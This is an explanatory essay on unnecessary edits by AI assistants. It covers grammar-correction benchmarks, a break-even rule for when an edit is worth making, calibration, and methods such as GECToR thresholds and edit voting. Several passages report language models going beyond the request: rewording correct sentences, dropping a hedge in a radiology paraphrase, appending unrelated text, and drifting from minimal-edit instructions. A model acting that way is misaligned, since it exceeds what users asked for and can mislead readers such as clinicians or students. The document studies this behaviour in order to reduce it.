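# When an AI Assistant Should Leave Correct Work Unchanged

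## What counts as an unnecessary edit, and when to leave work alone

AI assistants asked to correct grammar, revise documents, check translations or repair software often change parts that were already right. An unnecessary edit is a change that neither repairs an error nor carries out the request. Some unnecessary edits do damage, while others only take time to read. In grammar correction and translation, they are usually called overcorrection. The software equivalent is over-editing, which means changing more code than the fix requires, even if the result passes its tests. The opposite fault is over-abstention, which means making no change when the work needed one.

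A model can fix a real error and make needless changes in the same sentence. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) gives an example from BEA-2019, a benchmark of English essays with experts' corrections. The original sentence included "when the semester start" and said that students "can not get away from the sunshine, beach, and travelling". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, rightly changed "start" to "starts". It also contracted "can not" and changed "travelling" to "traveling", replacing a correct British spelling with a correct American one. It left "get away from" unchanged, although the expert had corrected it to "get over", and added an unrelated passage about a new employee at the end.

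An unnecessary edit can turn a correct phrase into an error. In *Grammatical Error Correction in Low Error Density Domains*, Flachs, Lacroix and colleagues (2020) built a simple corrector that replaced wording with alternatives the language model GPT-2 rated as more probable. In a sentence stating that all types of work are "callings" to individuals, it changed "callings" to "called". The result is ungrammatical, yet by GPT-2's scores it was a much larger improvement than the average genuine correction in the same collection. The original wording was rare but correct, and a system that replaces improbable words with probable ones cannot distinguish rare wording from a mistake.

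| The passage was | The assistant | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | repairs it | Error fixed | "start" becomes "starts" |
| Wrong | leaves it | Error missed | "get away from" stays |
| Right | leaves it | Correct work kept | "sunshine" stays |
| Right | makes it worse | Correct work damaged | "callings" becomes "called" |
| Right | rewords it to no benefit | Time wasted | "travelling" becomes "traveling" |

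An assistant can also find a real error and replace it with a different one. The work is still wrong, and the reader now has a bad edit to deal with.

The last two rows of the table are harder to tell apart than they look, because a rewording that seems harmless can change the meaning. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiology report in which extra space behind the breastbone is possibly explained by chronic lung disease. A language model's paraphrase dropped the "possibly", which could push a clinician towards treating a disease that nobody had diagnosed. Across five models, between 24% and 38% of paraphrases of single radiology sentences changed how certain the sentence sounded, and most of the models raised the certainty more often than they lowered it. Belem and colleagues asked for paraphrases and picked half of the sentences because they contained hedges,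 so the figures indicate how risky rewording is once it happens, not how often a correcting assistant rewords.

Whether an edit is unnecessary also depends on what the user asked for. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) distinguish two kinds of grammar correction. Minimal edits are the smallest changes that fix the errors, and they keep the writer's phrasing. Fluency edits also reword grammatical text so that it reads more naturally. A language teacher usually wants minimal edits, since students are supposed to learn from their own mistakes. A company preparing a brochure may well want fluency edits, in which case rewording correct sentences is part of the request. When the user has asked only for error correction, a sensible standard is the one in an audit prompt from *Edit Discovery in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), under which minor issues of style,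 verbosity and improvable wording do not count as needing an edit if the response is otherwise satisfactory.

Experts disagree about what counts as an error, even with clear instructions. Flachs and colleagues asked two trained annotators to mark errors in website text, making only minimal edits. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement on which sentences contained an error was 0.44 for general websites and 0.39 for the sites of governments, universities and similar bodies. A second expert would therefore have accepted some of the changes that a benchmark counts as overcorrection.

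### The break-even rule

An assistant that proposes an edit is making a bet. Let p be the probability that the edit is right. A right edit brings a benefit B compared with leaving the error in place, and a wrong one does harm H. Either way someone has to review it, at cost c. The expected value of the edit is then

pB − (1 − p)H − c

and the value of leaving the text alone is zero. The edit is worth making when the first quantity is greater than zero, which rearranges to

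p > (H + c) / (B + H).

Suppose fixing an error gains 1 point, damaging a correct passage loses 3, and each review loses 0.2. An edit is then worth making only if the chance that it is right exceeds 3.2 / 4, or 80%. The assistant should leave out an edit that is 70% likely to be right, even though it is more likely right than wrong.

The formula gives sensible results at the extremes. If wrong edits do no harm and only waste a reviewer's time, the threshold falls to 0.2, so edits can be worthwhile even if they are often wrong. If a wrong edit does harm of 9 instead of 3, the threshold rises to 0.92. If the reviewer's time is worth as much as the fix, no edit is worthwhile, however likely it is to be right. H is an average over all the ways an edit can be wrong, so a mix of harmful edits and harmless rewording gives a threshold in between. For example, if half of the wrong edits do harm of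 3 and the other half do none, H is 1.5 and the threshold is 0.68.

Review affects H as well as c. A reviewer who catches nine in ten wrong edits reduces the expected harm from 3 to 0.3, which lowers the threshold to about 0.38. This is a reason to show users every change and let them reject it. The benefit depends on the reviewer reading the changes, which is less likely when there is a long list of trivial ones.

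The reasoning is much older than language models. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to decide. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates his rule for a choice between two classes. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong decision and 0.2 for declining, the system should decide only when one class has a probability above 0.8. This example shares its numbers with the earlier one by coincidence, since 0.2 is here the penalty for declining rather than for reviewing, but the underlying rule is the same. Compared with declining, a right decision avoids a penalty of 0.2 and a wrong one adds 0.8, so B = 0.2, H = 0.8 and c = 0, and the formula above gives 0.8.

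*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the same arithmetic in a proposal for testing language models. It recommends telling a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target t, with 1 point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. A target of 0.75 implies a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). Without the 0.2 for reviewing, the threshold for an edit with a harm of 3 would also be 0.75. Including it raises the threshold to 0.8.

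### Asking first, or only flagging

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applies this kind of calculation to software that acts on a user's behalf. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. There are four possible outcomes, since the user either has that goal or does not, and the program either acts or does not. Horvitz gave each outcome a value between 0 and 1. The expected values of acting and of doing nothing are both straight lines when plotted against the probability of the goal. The program should act only when that probability is higher than the point where the lines cross, which is the break-even threshold in different notation.

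The threshold for acting depends on the circumstances. An unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is deep in another task, so the threshold is higher then. It is lower when the user is in a hurry and would lose more if the program failed to help. Likewise, a stray edit to a contract does far more harm on the morning of signing than in a first draft.

Horvitz then added a third option, asking the user. Asking usually does less harm than acting when the user doesn't want the action, but is usually less useful than acting when they do. This creates two thresholds instead of one. The program should do nothing when the probability that the user wants the action is low, ask when it is middling, and act when it is high.

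The width of the middle band, where the assistant should ask, depends on how much attention a question takes. Suppose that B = 1, H = 3 and c = 0.2, as before, that a question takes attention worth 0.5 to the user, and that the user always answers correctly, so right edits go ahead and wrong ones do not. Asking is then worth p − 0.5, and editing without asking is worth 4p − 3.2. The assistant should leave the text alone when p is below 0.5, ask when p is between 0.5 and 0.9, and edit when p is above 0.9. If the attention is worth only 0.3, the band runs from 0.3 to about 0.97. If it is worth 0.8, the band vanishes. Users who cannot judge the answer, such as a person asking about a language they do not read, benefit much less from being asked than this calculation assumes.

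A still lighter step is to flag a problem and change nothing. In LookOut's manual mode, users could have it show a red check mark on its icon whenever it would otherwise have acted, and they could hover over the icon to see what it proposed. Horvitz also recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly when the program is unsure. For example, when LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user.

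Flagging suits editing particularly well because an edit involves two separate uncertainties, whether the passage is wrong and whether the proposed repair is right, and a flag depends only on the first. An assistant may have good reason to suspect that "get away from the sunshine" is wrong but little basis for choosing between "get over" and "stay away from", since the choice depends on what the student meant. Its confidence in the repair might be well below 0.8 even when its confidence that the phrase is wrong is well above it.

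Each flag takes a little of the user's attention. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) reports a study in which participants set up AI partners that offered suggestions as they wrote. The participants opened 459 of the 1,100 suggestions that appeared, or about 42%. Those suggestions were about the writing in general rather than reports of errors, so the figure may not apply to flags, but the writers left more than half unopened even though they had chosen the partners themselves. *Code Review is a Conversation* (2026) says that an assistant commenting on proposed software changes may ask a question, request evidence, suggest a next step, pass the matter to a human reviewer or abstain. The paper treats over-commenting and under-intervening as opposite failures, and flagging every doubtful line would be over-commenting.

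### Why the error rate of the input matters

The same assistant can be useful on one set of texts and harmful on another because their error rates differ. The error rate is the share of texts that contain an error before any editing.

Suppose an editor fixes 80% of errors and alters 10% of correct sentences. If 100 of 1,000 sentences are wrong, it fixes 80 of them and alters 90 of the 900 correct ones, so only 80 of its 170 edits, or 47%, are right. If 500 are wrong, it fixes 400 and alters 50 correct ones, so 89% of its edits are right.

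That percentage is the editor's precision, the share of its edits that were right. Its recall is the share of the needed edits that it made, and this is 80% in both cases. Researchers in grammar correction usually combine the two in a score called F0.5, which gives precision more weight:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall).

For the first pile this comes to 1.25 × 0.47 × 0.80 / (0.25 × 0.47 + 0.80), or about 0.51.

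| | 100 of 1,000 wrong | 500 of 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fixed | 80 | 400 |
| Correct sentences altered | 90 | 50 |
| Precision | 47% | 89% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| F0.5 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Correct sentences before editing | 900 | 500 |
| Correct sentences after, if every alteration does damage | 890 | 850 |
| Net value with B = 1, H = 3, c = 0.2 | −224 | +160 |

The row for correct sentences before editing is the do-nothing baseline, the score for returning the input unchanged. The editor scores below it on the cleaner pile. With these penalties, the editor breaks even when a third of the sentences are wrong, which is also when its precision reaches the 80% threshold from the break-even rule.

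F0.5 does not show this. An editor that returns all 1,000 sentences untouched has a recall of zero, so its F0.5 is also zero, and on the cleaner pile the score ranks a harmful editor above one that changes nothing. F0.5 does favour caution among editors that make changes. One that fixed 50 of the 100 errors and altered 10 correct sentences would score 0.74, well above the harmful editor's 0.51. But the weight on precision is fixed in advance, regardless of how much harm a wrong edit would do in a contract or a medical report.

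Flachs and colleagues tested the effect on real text. They varied only the share of wrong sentences in existing collections, either by removing correct sentences or by adding ones that annotators had already corrected. Precision was highly sensitive to that share, but recall did not change. Precision still differed between collections after they had equalised that share, so other factors also affect it.

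Comparisons across whole collections are less controlled, but they show how much precision can vary. Flachs and colleagues found errors in 25.6% of sentences from general website text and 86.4% of sentences in JFLEG, a collection written by learners of English. Goto and colleagues ran Google's gemma-2-9b-it on both. Its recall was almost the same, 64% on the website text and 65% on JFLEG, but its precision was 29% on the website text and 73% on JFLEG. Part of the precision gap must come from the reference answers, because JFLEG's include fluency edits that would count as wrong in the website collection.

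Telling a model to edit less can also make it miss more errors. Karpo and Chernodub first instructed the open model Qwen3-8B to fix all errors, then to make minimal edits and not paraphrase. Precision rose from 45% to 56%, but recall fell from 47% to 28%, so the model left nearly three-quarters of the needed corrections unmade. F0.5 barely changed, from 45.6 to 46.7 out of 100.

### When a confidence score can stand in for p

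The break-even rule requires a probability, but an assistant usually supplies a score. A confidence gate, which lets an edit through only if its score reaches a threshold, can use 0.8 directly only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the edits scored at 0.8 are right. The standard illustration, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* takes from the statistician Dawid, is that it should rain on about 70% of the days for which a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

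Language models often fall short of this. The same paper reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after its initial training on text and less so after later reinforcement learning. Training directly towards a target helps only partly. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to read a required accuracy in its instructions and to answer only when it could meet it. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined rose from 19% to 49%, and its answers became more accurate. But at a target of 0.9, only about 81% of its answers were right. The model was answering questions rather than editing, but the lesson against taking a stated threshold at face value applies to both.

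A poorly calibrated score can still be useful if better edits get higher scores. Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a case falls, so with a threshold of 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) points out that rescaling the scores doesn't affect their ranking as long as the order stays the same. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compared three sizes of a model family and found that the largest had worse calibration error than the two smaller models but was the best at identifying which decisions to hand over to someone else.

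A developer sets the cut-off for such a score using held-out data, meaning examples not used in training. People mark a few hundred proposed edits as right or wrong, and the developer sorts them by score and finds where edits stop being right often enough. Suppose there are 300 edits, all with scores above 0.9, and 95 of the top hundred are right, 82 of the next hundred, and 66 of the last hundred. A cut-off of 0.8 would let all of them through. The cut-off should fall after the second hundred, whatever the score is at that point.

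The edits closest to the cut-off have to meet the threshold by themselves, so the average across all edits can mislead. All 300 edits together are 81% right, which is above the threshold of 0.8. But with the values used above, the last hundred have a total benefit of 66 and a combined harm and review burden of 122.

The held-out examples also need to resemble the text the assistant will work on, especially in their error rate. The imaginary editor in the table was right in 89% of its edits when half the sentences were wrong, and a developer who tested it only on that set would have accepted all of its edits. On the cleaner set, the same edits were right less than half the time.

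## Grammar correction: measuring changes to correct sentences

Researchers in grammar correction adopted F0.5, which gives precision more weight than recall, at the CoNLL-2014 shared task. The previous year's task had used F1, which weights the two equally. In 2014, 13 teams corrected the same 50 English essays, written by non-native speakers studying in Singapore. Ng, Wu and colleagues (2014) argued in *The CoNLL-2014 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* that people will only adopt a checker whose corrections are highly accurate, and that missing an error is "not as bad as proposing an erroneous correction". They offered no data on users, but the BEA-2019 benchmark also uses F0.5.

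One example is a student's sentence beginning "There is no a doubt, tracking system has brought many benefits". The annotator made three edits, changing "a doubt" to "doubt", "system" to "systems" and "has" to "have". A program that makes only the first edit has perfect precision and a recall of one third, so its F1 is 0.50 and its F0.5 is 0.71.

The new score changed the ranking. The entry from the Nara Institute of Science and Technology found 29% of the errors, almost as many as the winner's 30%, but only 22% of its edits were right, compared with 40% of the winner's. It came ninth, though it would have come fifth under F1. Caution alone was not enough to rank highly either. The University of Franche-Comté's entry had a precision of 70%, but it corrected fewer than 2% of the errors and finished eleventh.

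### How the scorer matches edits

A correction program usually returns a whole sentence, so the scorer must first work out what changed. The standard tool is ERRANT, which Bryant, Felice and Briscoe introduced in *Automatic Annotation and Evaluation of Error Types for Grammatical Error Correction* (2017). It lines up the original and corrected sentences word by word, giving priority to pairs of words that share a part of speech or a dictionary form, and then merges some neighbouring changes into single edits. For example, if "We took a guide tour on center city" has become "We took a guided tour of the city center", ERRANT pairs "guide" with "guided".

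ERRANT does the same with the expert's corrected version, called the reference, and compares the two lists of edits. An edit counts as correct only if a reference edit replaces the same words with the same new words. Every other edit is a false positive and lowers precision, while a reference edit without a match lowers recall. Both lists have to come from the same procedure, because an annotator might record the change from "have eating" to "has eaten" as two edits where the software records one. The edits would then not match, even though the corrected sentences are identical.

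A false positive can therefore be a change that damages a correct phrase, rewords it harmlessly, repairs a real error in different words from the expert's, or repairs an error the expert overlooked. F0.5 counts all four the same way.

### Test sets for minimal edits and for fluency

The references in CoNLL-2014 and BEA-2019 contain minimal edits. *JFLEG* (Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault, 2017) argues that a text corrected this way can be grammatical and still sound wrong. One learner wrote "they just creat impression such well that people are drag to buy it". The minimal correction is "They just create an impression so well that people are dragged to buy it." The fluency correction uses "such a good impression that people are compelled to buy it".

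JFLEG contains 1,511 sentences from English-language exams, each with four human corrections. Napoles and colleagues asked the correctors to make each sentence sound natural to a native speaker but to avoid unnecessary changes. Even so, the corrected sentences differed from the originals by an average of 13 characters, compared with 3 to 6 in the other collections the researchers examined.

The usual score for JFLEG is GLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the output shares with the human corrections and penalises sequences that the humans changed and the program did not. On the test half of JFLEG, a program that changes nothing scores 40.5 out of 100, and one human's corrections score 62.4 when compared with the others'.

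The choice of test set can reverse a ranking. Napoles and colleagues compared four programs. The one from Adam Mickiewicz University had the best score on CoNLL-2014 and the lowest GLEU score on JFLEG. A neural translation system from Cambridge came third on CoNLL-2014 and first on JFLEG, where human judges also preferred it. But the Cambridge system changed the meaning of 15 of the 100 sentences that the researchers inspected. For example, it turned "First, advertissment make me to buy some thing unplanly" into "First, please let me buy something bad", which is fluent but no longer mentions advertising.

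### ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024

When ChatGPT appeared, it did well on the fluency test and badly on the minimal-edit tests. In *Is ChatGPT a Highly Fluent Grammatical Error Correction System?*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT with programs trained specifically to correct grammar, including one based on Google's T5 model. The table gives ChatGPT's scores when its instructions included three worked examples.

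| Test set | Measure | ChatGPT | T5 large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2014 | Precision | 51.3 | 72.2 |
| | Recall | 62.4 | 51.4 |
| | F0.5 | 53.2 | 66.8 |
| BEA-2019 | Precision | 34.0 | 73.4 |
| | Recall | 70.2 | 67.0 |
| | F0.5 | 37.9 | 72.0 |
| JFLEG | GLEU | 63.5 | 62.8 |

On BEA-2019, ChatGPT found slightly more of the errors than T5, but two-thirds of its edits did not match the reference. Three postgraduate students rated how ChatGPT, T5, Grammarly and another specialised program corrected 150 CoNLL-2014 sentences. They found ChatGPT's corrections the most fluent and the least likely to leave errors behind, but ChatGPT also overcorrected most often, especially in short sentences. *ChatGPT or Grammarly?* (2023) likewise found that ChatGPT missed the fewest errors of the three systems it compared.

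The wording of the instructions made a large difference to GPT-4's scores. Coyne, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Grammatical Error Correction*, tried ten prompts on the development half of JFLEG. With "Make this sound more fluent", GPT-4 scored 24.5, which is worse than the 38.2 for leaving the sentences unchanged, even though JFLEG is designed to reward fluency. GPT-4 scored 60.1 with the best prompt, which asked it to fix all grammatical and spelling errors and to return a copy of the sentence if there were none. With two examples added to that prompt, it scored a record 65.0 on the JFLEG test half. On BEA-2019, the same prompt gave it an F0.5 of 52.8, against 72.9 for a specialised program.

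Similar reports followed in 2024. *To Ask LLMs about English Grammaticality, Prompt Them in a Different Language* (Behzad, Zeldes and Schneider, 2024) lists Davis and colleagues among several groups who found that the models' corrections were fluent and grammatical but changed much more than necessary. It also cites Katinskaia and Yangarber, who found that GPT significantly altered sentences in Czech, German, Russian, Spanish and Ukrainian, and sometimes changed their meaning. Zeng and colleagues found that overcorrection happened mostly in advanced learners' writing. Advanced learners write more correct sentences for a model to alter, which would help to explain this.

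### Edits to error-free text in 2026

Overcorrection by language models is avoidable. In *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025) trained one of Google's small Gemma models, which achieved the best BEA-2019 score then recorded for a single model. General-purpose models without such training still overcorrected in 2026, and the most detailed measurements of this are for Chinese text.

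In *CLFEC*, Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled about 925 paragraphs on current affairs, finance, law and medicine. They inserted language errors, factual errors or both into professionally written text. In one legal paragraph, they changed the maximum fine from 500,000 yuan to 300,000. They also left some paragraphs free of errors, so any edit to those is unnecessary unless the annotators missed an error.

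The paper measures overcorrection by the edit rate, the number of edits per 100 characters. A perfect proofreader would make 0.72 edits per 100 characters in the paragraphs with both language and factual errors, 0.47 in those with only language errors, 0.33 in those with only factual errors, and none in those with no errors.

Kai and colleagues tried four ways of using each model. The simplest was a single prompt. In two-pass retrieval, the model first corrected the language without any outside help, then searched the web and corrected the facts in its own revised text. In one-pass retrieval, it searched first and corrected language and facts together. The fourth method was an agent that scanned the paragraph, wrote a to-do list of things to check, and then worked through the list, searching where necessary. These are the edit rates on the error-free subset:

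| Model | Single prompt | Two-pass retrieval | One-pass retrieval | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.46 | 1.15 | 1.09 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The paragraphs average 466 characters, so DeepSeek with two-pass retrieval made about five edits to a typical paragraph that needed none. Its first-pass instructions were to change only clear errors and not to add or delete words to make a sentence smoother. The models often justified such edits by calling the new wording "more formal" or "more standard".

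Kai and colleagues blame the second pass, in which the model rereads text it has already corrected and, finding few errors left, edits for style. This explanation fits GLM and Kimi, which edited less when they did everything in one pass, but not DeepSeek and Qwen, whose rates hardly changed. The latter two made more than twice as many edits with either kind of retrieval as with a single prompt, so something about adding search results seems to have prompted edits by itself.

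Kai and colleagues credit the agent's restraint to its to-do list, which makes the model name each problem before editing and so gives it a chance to drop those that are only matters of taste. A checking tool also rejected any edit that did not point to one exact place in the original. With DeepSeek, the agent made 64% fewer edits to error-free text than one-pass retrieval did, but compared with the single prompt, the reduction was only from 0.46 to 0.39. Qwen's agent made more than twice as many edits as its single prompt. They suggest that some models drift from their instructions over many steps.

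Systems that made fewer changes to correct text did not always miss more errors. Across the whole collection, DeepSeek's agent corrected 70% of the errors, compared with 66% for one-pass retrieval. GLM's agent, which edited error-free text the least, corrected 59%, compared with 69% for one-pass retrieval. Kai and colleagues scored the systems with F1 instead of F0.5 because they considered precision and recall equally important for this kind of work. Missing an incorrect fine in a legal text is arguably a more serious failure than rewording a correct sentence.

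The collection has far more errors than most published writing, about 49 per 10,000 characters. Kai and colleagues ran three commercial proofreading products on two million characters of professional text, mostly from government websites, and could confirm an average of only 4 errors per 10,000. The products miss many errors, so this example assumes a true rate of 10. GLM's agent makes about 15 edits per 10,000 characters of error-free text. Even if it also fixed all 10 errors, only 40% of its edits would be right, half the share required in the previous section's break-even example. All four models predate the leading ones of late 2026, which may do better.

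### Valid corrections that the reference lacks

In much of this evidence, an edit counts as wrong because one or two experts did not make it, but experts differ a great deal. The two annotators for CoNLL-2014, a lecturer in English and a freelance linguist, marked 2,397 and 3,331 errors in the same essays. When Ng and colleagues scored each annotator against the other, precision, the share of one annotator's corrections that matched the other's, was 50% in one direction and 37% in the other. By that standard, about half or more of a professional's corrections would count as overcorrections.

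The organisers also let teams propose alternative corrections, which the same annotators judged. Only three teams did so, but every team's score increased once the accepted alternatives counted. The top F0.5 rose from 37.3 to 45.6, and a different team ranked first.

Fang and colleagues tested the objection more directly by rescoring ChatGPT on CoNLL-2014 with ten experts' corrections in place of the official ones. Its best F0.5 rose from 53.2 to 71.7, just below the 72.6 that individual experts average when scored against the others. T5's rose from 66.8 to 81.2. The gap between them shrank from 13.6 points to 9.5, so alternatives missing from the official corrections account for roughly 30% of ChatGPT's apparent disadvantage. T5 also scored well above the human average, which suggests that F0.5 favours a program that makes mostly safe corrections over an expert who attempts the difficult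 ones.

References also contain plain errors that annotators missed. Staruch and colleagues asked a Llama model to tidy the spacing in the corrected text of three widely used datasets, and in 6% to 8% of the examples it changed something else. They checked samples of these extra changes and judged 72% to 81% of them necessary, such as deleting the second "and" from "to a cafe and and I drank a drink". They estimate that at least 5% to 6% of the annotations are wrong, which is too few to explain a precision of 34%.

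The error-free subset of CLFEC largely avoids the problem. Kai and colleagues acknowledge that using a single reference may penalise valid edits, but a paragraph without errors has no alternative corrections. Their annotators also reviewed the models' suggestions over several rounds and fixed or recorded real errors that had been missed. Some of the remaining edits may be good Chinese, but they are unnecessary because the models' task was to correct errors.

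Another objection is that readers may like the rewording. Coyne and colleagues had crowdworkers rate corrections from 0 to 10, and the GPT models did well despite their low scores on BEA-2019. But the raters were told to look for preserved meaning and fluent, natural-sounding English, so their instructions favored models that improved the style of correct sentences. The ratings are good evidence of what people want from a revision, but weaker evidence of what they want when they ask only for corrections.

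Language learners have particular reason to want only their mistakes fixed. *When Less is More*, a post from CASS, a corpus-linguistics centre at Lancaster University, gives the example "I enjoy to watch movies". A teacher would change "to watch" to "watching", and the student could see what was wrong. If an assistant returns "I'm a big film fan" instead, the English is fine, but the verb the student got wrong is gone. The post's author, who has taught English in South Korea, relies on the Noticing Hypothesis, which holds that learners tend to acquire a form when they consciously notice it. The post gives no measurements of learning, so its argument rests on that hypothesis and on classroom experience. In the 2026 study by Sumner and Dillon that the post describes, GPT-4o kept reverting to overcorrection on essays by Korean learners, however carefully the researchers worded their instructions.

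## Grammar correction: thresholds, voting and training that hold edits back

*GECToR* (Omelianchuk, Atrasevych and colleagues, 2020) describes a grammar corrector built at Grammarly before large language models took over much of this work. The program corrects a sentence by attaching a tag to each word, so it cannot rewrite the sentence freely. The KEEP tag leaves the word as it is. Other tags delete the word, replace it with another, add a word after it, or change its form, for example from plural to singular. The program applies the tags and then tags the result again, because some corrections depend on others. Given "A ten years old boy go school", it changes "go" to "goes" in the first pass and adds "to" in the second.

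GECToR still made many unnecessary edits, so Omelianchuk and colleagues added two settings to reduce them. One is a bias, a fixed amount that the program adds to the probability of KEEP for every word. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.60 to replacing "travelling" with "traveling" and 0.40 to keeping it. The program would normally make the replacement, but a bias of 0.35 raises the score for KEEP to 0.75, so the word stays. If these are the only two possible tags, the replacement needs a probability above 0.675.

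The other setting is a minimum error probability for the sentence. A separate layer of the model estimates how likely a sentence is to contain an error, and the program leaves the whole sentence unchanged if the estimate is below the minimum.

Omelianchuk and colleagues chose the values by random search, trying different pairs on the BEA-2019 development set, a collection of essays reserved for tuning. These are the results for their best single model, before and after they added the settings:

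| Test set | Settings | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEA-2019 development | Off | 52.6 | 43.0 | 50.3 |
| | On | 66.0 | 33.8 | 55.5 |
| CoNLL-2014 | Off | 66.7 | 49.9 | 62.5 |
| | On | 77.5 | 40.2 | 65.3 |

For every 100 corrections in the BEA-2019 reference, the unrestrained program made about 43 right edits and 39 wrong ones. With the settings on, it made 34 right edits and 17 wrong ones. The settings therefore stopped about 30 edits, 30% of which were right.

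Whether a search like this one stops at a sensible point depends on what F0.5 rewards. The score can also be written as

F0.5 = 1.25 × right edits / (all edits + 0.25 × needed edits).

One more edit adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction and, on average, 1.25p to the top, where p is the probability that the edit is right. The score therefore rises only if p is greater than 0.8 times the current F0.5. For GECToR on the development essays, this threshold is 0.8 × 0.555, or 44%, far below the 80% in the break-even example. The threshold also falls on text with few errors, where it should rise, because precision and F0.5 are both low there. A developer who tunes for F0.5 will therefore accept less certain edits on such text. At an F0.5 of 0.37, an edit needs only a 30% chance of being right.

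Developers also have to retune the settings for each model. Omelianchuk and colleagues chose a bias of 0.10 and a minimum of 0.41 for a version built on the language model BERT, but 0.35 and 0.66 for one built on XLNet. For *GECToR*, a later reimplementation, gotutiyan tried every pair of values from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. The best pair for XLNet was a bias of 0 and a minimum of 0.6, and the program scored 71.5 on the BEA-2019 test set, close to the original's 72.4.

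### Voting over eight corrections

GECToR's settings act on the model's probabilities, which users of commercial language models often cannot see. Goto and colleagues use agreement between answers instead. They have one model correct the same sentence eight times, with enough randomness that the answers differ. ERRANT then extracts the edits from each answer, and a program counts how many answers contain each edit. The program applies to the original sentence only the edits whose count reaches a threshold, τ.

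Suppose a model corrects "Yesterday he go to the market and buyed some fruit" three times:

- Yesterday he went to the market and bought some fruit.
- Yesterday, he went to the market and bought some fruit.
- Yesterday he went to the market and got fresh fruit.

| Edit | Count |
|---|---|
| "go" becomes "went" | 3 |
| "buyed" becomes "bought" | 2 |
| "buyed" becomes "got" | 1 |
| A comma after "Yesterday" | 1 |
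| "some" becomes "fresh" | 1 |

With τ = 2, the program applies the top two edits and returns "Yesterday he went to the market and bought some fruit." With τ = 3, it leaves "buyed" in place because the three answers did not all use the same replacement. A strict threshold can therefore leave an error that the model corrected in every answer.

Picking the best whole answer would not work as well, because every answer may contain its own needless edit. Goto and colleagues tried a method that picks the answer most similar to the others. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it scored 22.8 on CWEB-G, the general website text that Flachs and colleagues collected, while a single ordinary correction scored 22.9.

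Voting raised that score to 36.9. Precision rose from 19.8% to 37.9%, while recall fell from 61.5% to 33.1%. For every 100 corrections in the reference, Llama alone had made about 62 right edits and 249 wrong ones. After voting, it made about 33 right edits and 54 wrong ones. Part of this improvement has little to do with grammar. Llama sometimes kept writing after the end of the sentence, as it did with the passage about a new employee, and voting removes this extra text because it varies from one answer to the next. The scores of the two other general-purpose models rose less, and their recall fell less. Google's gemma-2-9b-it went from 33.0 to 42.7, with recall down 12 points, and Qwen3-8B went from 38.5 to 42.9, with recall down 7.

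Goto and colleagues chose τ separately for each collection, using its development set. The best values out of eight were:

| Model | Website text (CWEB-G) | Learners' essays (BEA-2019) | Fluency edits (JFLEG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-9b-it | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 7 | 1 |

Edits with more votes were generally more precise in all three collections, but the corrector needs to gain more precision in some collections than in others. Most sentences on websites are correct, so only unanimous edits are worth keeping. Nearly every sentence in JFLEG needs work, and scoring against its references favors rewording. There are only a few ways to supply a missing article but many ways to improve a clumsy phrase, so good rewordings rarely get many votes, and a high threshold would discard them.

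The same thing can happen with ordinary errors when there are enough of them. On German learners' writing, which needed more changes per sentence than any of the five other non-English collections, voting reduced gemma-3-12b-it's recall from 54% to 40% while precision stayed at about 57%, so F0.5 fell from 56.5 to 52.8. Voting helped on Hindi and Ukrainian text, which needed the fewest changes. It also helped on Czech, though Czech needed almost as many changes as German.

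Generating eight answers takes roughly eight times as much computation as generating one. In tests with between 1 and 32 answers, the benefit of voting levelled off at about four answers for BEA-2019 and eight for the website text. Voting also makes the score depend less on the wording of the prompt. Goto and colleagues tried ten prompts with gemma-2-9b-it on the BEA-2019 development set. Single corrections scored 43.9 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.6 between prompts, while voting scored 50.7, with a standard deviation of 1.2.

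### Training on sentences that need no correction

Training takes more computation at the start but need not add any to each correction. The simplest way to make a model more restrained is to train it to return correct sentences unchanged. Developers of earlier neural correctors often removed such examples from the training data because their models missed too many errors. Staruch and colleagues reasoned that large language models need more of these examples because they change too much correct text.

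They tested this on gemma-2-9b-it with three versions of the same training data. The first contained only sentences with errors. The second was the original data, in which about 30% of the sentences were already correct. For the third, they added each corrected sentence as a new example that should stay unchanged, which raised the share of correct sentences to about 60%. For instance, if the data corrected "Alice have a cat" to "Alice has a cat", they added an example in which "Alice has a cat" stays the same.

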